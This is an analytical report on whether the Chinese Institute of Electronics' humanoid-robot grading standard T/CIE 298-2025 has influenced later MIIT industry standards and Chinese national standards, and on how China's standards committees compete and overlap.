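None of CIE's three recent standards on robots and AI is known to have become an industry or national standard. The closest case is T/CIE 298-2025, which is similar to an industry standard of November 2026 for which MIIT listed CIE as the first drafter. But MIIT had planned the industry standard before CIE released T/CIE 298-2025, so the two were probably parallel projects.

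A group standard can also have influence without conversion, if other standards cite it or if companies use it to test and buy products.

| Form of uptake | Evidence for T/CIE 298-2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Citation by another standard | One Shanghai draft, itself a group standard |
| Use in product tests or purchasing | Unclear |
| Conversion into an industry standard | MIIT issued a similar standard in November 2026, but conversion is unconfirmed |
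| Conversion into a national standard | Not eligible before about May 2027 |

### The citation in Shanghai

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's August 2025 draft on household-robot data lists T/CIE 298-2025 as a normative reference, meaning a document needed to apply the draft. It does not list the association's own scale for embodied intelligence, T/SAIAS 016-2024. The drafters may have found CIE's scale more relevant because it deals only with humanoids.

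However, no clause in the draft uses T/CIE 298-2025. The draft takes its terms and data quality requirements from the other three standards on its reference list. Like CIE's scale, it has levels L1 to L5, but it defines them itself to describe data and household tasks, so an assessor could grade a dataset without consulting the CIE standard.

This is weak evidence of uptake, especially because the document is a consultation draft of another voluntary standard. A standard that required testers to determine a robot's level under T/CIE 298-2025 would be much stronger evidence.

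### Tests and purchasing

Companies may have used T/CIE 298-2025 to test or buy robots without announcing it. A test report, certificate or tender with the standard's number on it would be good evidence of such use.

Analysts expect grading under MIIT's industry standard to affect purchasing. CFi.CN's *人形机器人标准落地 评测与数据双主线受益* (2026) summarized a research note predicting that makers with reproducible test records and good case studies will get onto purchasing lists more easily. Buyers who want a graded robot can now choose between the two scales, and would probably prefer the one with the ministry's backing. If so, T/CIE 298-2025 had less than 18 months to establish itself.

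### The industry standard of November 2026

MIIT's plan for the industry standard appears in a list of projects, *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划*, that the ministry put out for comment in March 2025. Five of the projects concerned humanoid robots, covering training grounds, training data, the grading of intelligence, electric joints and dexterous hands. MIIT listed CIE, the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center and the Shanghai humanoid centre as the drafters for the grading project. Both centres also helped write T/CIE 298-2025.

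On 16 November 2026 MIIT issued five standards, effective immediately, in its Announcement No. 30, 中金在线 reported. Their subjects match those of the five projects. MIIT had allowed 12 months for each project but issued the standards about 20 months after the draft list.

The dates make it unlikely that MIIT simply converted T/CIE 298-2025 into an industry standard. The ministry proposed its grading standard two months before China Daily reported the group standard's release, so it can't have been responding to the group standard's success. But the same organizations worked on both documents and used the same four dimensions, so they presumably reused a good deal of text. Any acknowledgement of this would most likely be in the industry standard's foreword.

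CIE may have issued the group standard first because it could act much faster than the ministry. That would have given makers an early version to try while the ministry's version went through approval. There is no public record of what the drafters learned from such trials, if any took place.

MIIT's industry standard has six levels, from L0 to L5, one more than CIE's. If the drafters only added a level at the bottom for robots with little or no intelligence, an L3 robot on CIE's scale would still be L3 on MIIT's. If they also moved the boundaries between the other levels, the same robot could get two different grades. "L3" may now have three different meanings, one each on the CIE, Shanghai and MIIT scales.

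### How a group standard becomes a national standard

On 18 August 2023, the State Administration for Market Regulation issued detailed rules for turning group standards into recommended national standards. SESEC's *Interim Provisions on Conversion of Association Standards into Recommended National Standards* (2023) is an English translation of them. The rules don't cover industry standards, so they did not apply to MIIT's project.

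The group standard must suit the scope of a national standard, and its technical content must be "advanced and leading". The society that issued it must comply with the national standard on good practice for such bodies. The group standard must also have been on the national platform for two years, with good results.

The society itself must apply, although the national standardization authority can suggest that it do so. Its application must include records of research and tests, the comments it received on the draft, and proof that the standard has worked well. Experts then consider how many people use the standard, how urgently the country needs a national version, what it costs to implement, and whether the public can obtain the documents it cites. If several group standards cover the same subject, the authority chooses the best.

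An approved project goes to a national technical committee, which can skip the preparatory stage. It can also cut the consultation to as little as seven days if the group standard already has wide support. The committee has 12 months to submit the text for final approval, or the authority ends the project. The technical content should stay the same in principle. The preface must state that the document adopts a group standard and give that standard's T/ number, so readers can recognize a conversion.

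T/CIE 298-2025 cannot meet the two-year condition before about the end of May 2027. The exact date depends on when CIE posted it on the national platform.

Proving good results could be a bigger obstacle. A reference in one draft would be weak proof, so CIE would need evidence from makers, laboratories or buyers. The new industry standard could also weaken the application, because the experts might see less need for a national standard on a subject that MIIT has just covered.

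CIE could also face competition from Shanghai. T/SAIAS 016-2024 should already have passed the two-year mark, but the authority would have to decide whether grading embodied intelligence is the same subject as grading humanoid robots.

### The six national standards of October 2026

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots did not come from T/CIE 298-2025. The market regulator announced them in October 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027, according to CCTV News. Five form a series on technical requirements, and the sixth covers platforms for testing robots in simulation. At least two parts of the series, one on motion control and one on operation, have numbers beginning with GB/T 48317, according to the Economic Information Daily. The GB/T prefix means they are recommended standards.

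Work on the series issued in October 2026 almost certainly began before the release of T/CIE 298-2025. *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (The Beijing News, 24 April 2025) described a national series on technical requirements for humanoids that covered perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, and task execution. The Beijing centre led the part on motion control. According to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily, 2026), the issued series has parts on the same four subjects plus a general part, and the Beijing centre again led motion control.

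The authorities therefore approved the series about a month before CIE released its standard, and a conversion would have had to wait until 2027. The drafters could still have borrowed from CIE's standard, because they had almost 18 months after the approval to work on the text. The Beijing centre, which had led the drafting of T/CIE 298-2025, also led or co-led four parts of the series. Three of CIE's dimensions (perception, decision-making and execution) correspond closely to those parts, but collaboration has no part of its own.

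The national series differs from CIE's scale in setting minimum values instead of levels. E Lei, the Beijing centre's head of standards, told Beijing Daily that the figures are "a floor, not a ceiling". They include:

| Ability | Value in the national series |
| --- | --- |
| Updating data on the robot's own state | At least 200 times a second |
| Calculating whole-body movement | Every 20 milliseconds or faster |
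| Top stable walking speed on flat ground, unloaded | At least 1 metre a second |
| Grasping a rigid object with one arm | At least 90 percent success |
| Grasping an object that deforms or breaks easily | At least 85 percent success |
| Extracting and combining information | At least 95 percent accuracy |

The public descriptions of T/CIE 298-2025 do not include numbers like these. A warehouse could use them to reject a robot that drops one box in five, whatever its level on CIE's scale. But a minimum does not help a buyer choose between two robots that both pass, as a grading scale is meant to do. The two kinds of standard could work well together if CIE or MIIT tied each level to the tests in the national series.

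Beijing Daily also described 0.5 metres a second as a safety "red line" in the national standards. That is misleading, because the standards are voluntary and only recommend this as the top speed for a robot approaching people.

On 2 December 2026 MIIT invited comments on plans for nine mandatory national standards, in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). The standards would cover subjects including electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. The ethics standard would require robots to keep identifying themselves to people as robots and to have a button that turns off their emotional mode, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The plans are still proposals, with a one-week comment period, but the finished standards would bind every maker. CIE would then have to raise the "general safety baseline" in T/CIE 298-2025 wherever it was lower than the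 mandatory requirements.

### MIIT/TC08, the committee that CIE runs

CIE now influences government standards mainly as the secretariat of MIIT/TC08. Under MIIT's earlier plan for the committee, the organization hosting the secretariat must provide its working conditions and supporting funds.

CIE issues its own group standards on humanoids and also runs the daily work of the committee responsible for the ministry's standards on them. It could take an idea from a T/CIE document into an industry standard without formally converting the document, and outsiders would have trouble tracing it. This may have happened with the grading standard, which MIIT originally assigned to its AI standardization committee but which was MIIT/TC08's responsibility by the time it came out.

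MIIT/TC08 has 76 members, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. More than half come from companies, all of them Chinese-owned. MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, is the chairman, and Liang Jing of CIE is vice-chair and secretary-general. Its six working groups cover general matters, limbs and components, brain-inspired and intelligent computing, complete machines, applications, and safety.

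SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* makes it possible to compare the committee with the known drafters of T/CIE 298-2025. All six have people on it:

| Drafter of T/CIE 298-2025 | Role in MIIT/TC08 |
| --- | --- |
| Beijing humanoid centre | Vice-chair |
| Shanghai humanoid centre | Vice-chair |
| Unitree | Vice-chair |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Deputy secretary-general and one ordinary member |
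| Zhejiang humanoid centre | Member |
| UBTech | Member |

A maker that disliked CIE's scale would thus meet many of the same organizations when MIIT wrote its own scale. But the committee is much broader than the known group of drafters. It includes potential users of robots, such as the retailer JD.com, the carmaker Chery and the power company China Southern Power Grid. These users have more reason than robot makers to want demanding levels.

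The committee held its first public event in Beijing on 28 February 2026 and released a standards system, a plan of the standards the field needs. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users helped develop it, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). Its six parts closely match the subjects of the working groups, except that one part covers both safety and ethics. The committee also chose 52 standards to write first, on subjects such as safety and data.

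In August 2026, MIIT sought comments on a guide that calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua. One of its aims is to standardize how robots' capabilities are graded, so the November standard may be only the first official document on grading.

Other projects cover particular jobs. In June 2026 Xinhua reported that MIIT was planning industry standards for humanoids in electrical substations and appliance factories. Wheeled robots cannot reach about 30 percent of the inspection points in a substation, and the substation standard would set requirements and test methods for humanoids that can reach them. A grid company would probably find this more useful than an overall intelligence level.

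That same month, MIIT/TC08 also led the launch of a platform that gives each humanoid robot a unique identity from manufacture to recycling, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

### Standards that other bodies led

CIE has been much less prominent in government standards outside the grading of humanoids. CAICT and more than 40 other organizations drafted the first industry standard for embodied AI, YD/T 6770-2026, which took effect on 1 June 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026). It covers how to set up the test environment, build a library of tasks and calculate the results, the Economic Information Daily reported. Testers can use simulation, a real environment or both.

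The CAICT standard provides a common way to run a test, which the public descriptions of T/CIE 298-2025 lack. It does not seem to sort systems into levels, so it complements CIE's scale more than it competes with it.

Two other institutions shaped GB/Z 177-2026, the guidance document on grading AI terminals. SESEC's *AI Terminal Grading Standards Underway In China* describes a May 2025 meeting at which national committees on AI and on audio and video equipment worked on the proposals with more than 200 company experts. CAICT presented the work plan, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) presented the plan for the national standards. CESI is a state institute, separate from the association CESA. SESEC's account of the meeting does not mention CIE.

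The first batch of terminal standards covers phones, computers, televisions, smart glasses, vehicle cockpits, speakers and earphones, as CGTN reported. It does not cover robots, so the series does not yet compete with T/CIE 298-2025. Two general standards set out the levels and the tests, and separate standards adapt them to each product. This structure may be a useful model for robots, where a similar series could set different requirements for each job.

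CESI also led GB/T 45288.2-2025, the national standard on evaluating large models. The published text lists more than 70 drafting organizations, including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association but not CIE. It cites no T/CIE standard, even in its bibliography.

That national standard overlaps at least in subject with T/CIE 257-2024, on the quality of large-model systems for text. Under the national standard, testers give a text model 12 basic tasks, such as summarizing and translating, and five advanced ones, such as mathematics and writing code. Each ability needs at least 200 test items, and testers average the results of three runs. A model must pass the basic tests before it takes the advanced ones, but the standard sets no pass mark. T/CIE 257-2024 might set one, but only its title is public.

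CIE could in theory apply soon to have T/CIE 257-2024 converted into a national standard. Its number gives the year as 2024, but a university's catalogue entry for *大模型系统质量要求 第1部分文本类型* gives the year of publication as 2025, which would make 2027 the earliest CIE could apply. Either way, CIE would have to explain why China needs another national standard so similar to one CESI has already written.

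### Competition between the committees

CESI is also the secretariat of the national AI committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, which writes national standards on embodied intelligence. SESEC speculates that MIIT/TC08 will probably complicate competition in this field. It notes that MIIT had already set up its own AI committee, MIIT/TC01, in 2024, creating a rival to the national committee.

CESI has publicly promised to coordinate closely with MIIT/TC08 and align standards and test benchmarks. The promise has some substance because the two bodies share people. CESI's Sun Chuanxing is a deputy secretary-general of MIIT/TC08 and the main liaison for the national committee's working group on embodied intelligence. CESI experts also co-chair the MIIT/TC08 working group on brain-inspired and intelligent computing.

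A table of projects in SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* provides the best evidence on how the committees divide the work. SESEC lists the national committee's own project on grading embodied intelligence as cancelled but gives no reason. The committees may have agreed to leave grading to MIIT/TC08, or the project may have failed for unrelated reasons. Either way, the cancellation removed a possible national competitor to the scale that CIE helped MIIT write.

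Some overlap remains. The national committee is still drafting guidelines for evaluating embodied intelligence, and CESI has released a test benchmark, EIbench. A robot maker could therefore receive a level under an MIIT/TC08 standard, a test result under CAICT's method and a score on CESI's benchmark. Unless the committees align these, a buyer would have no simple way to compare them.
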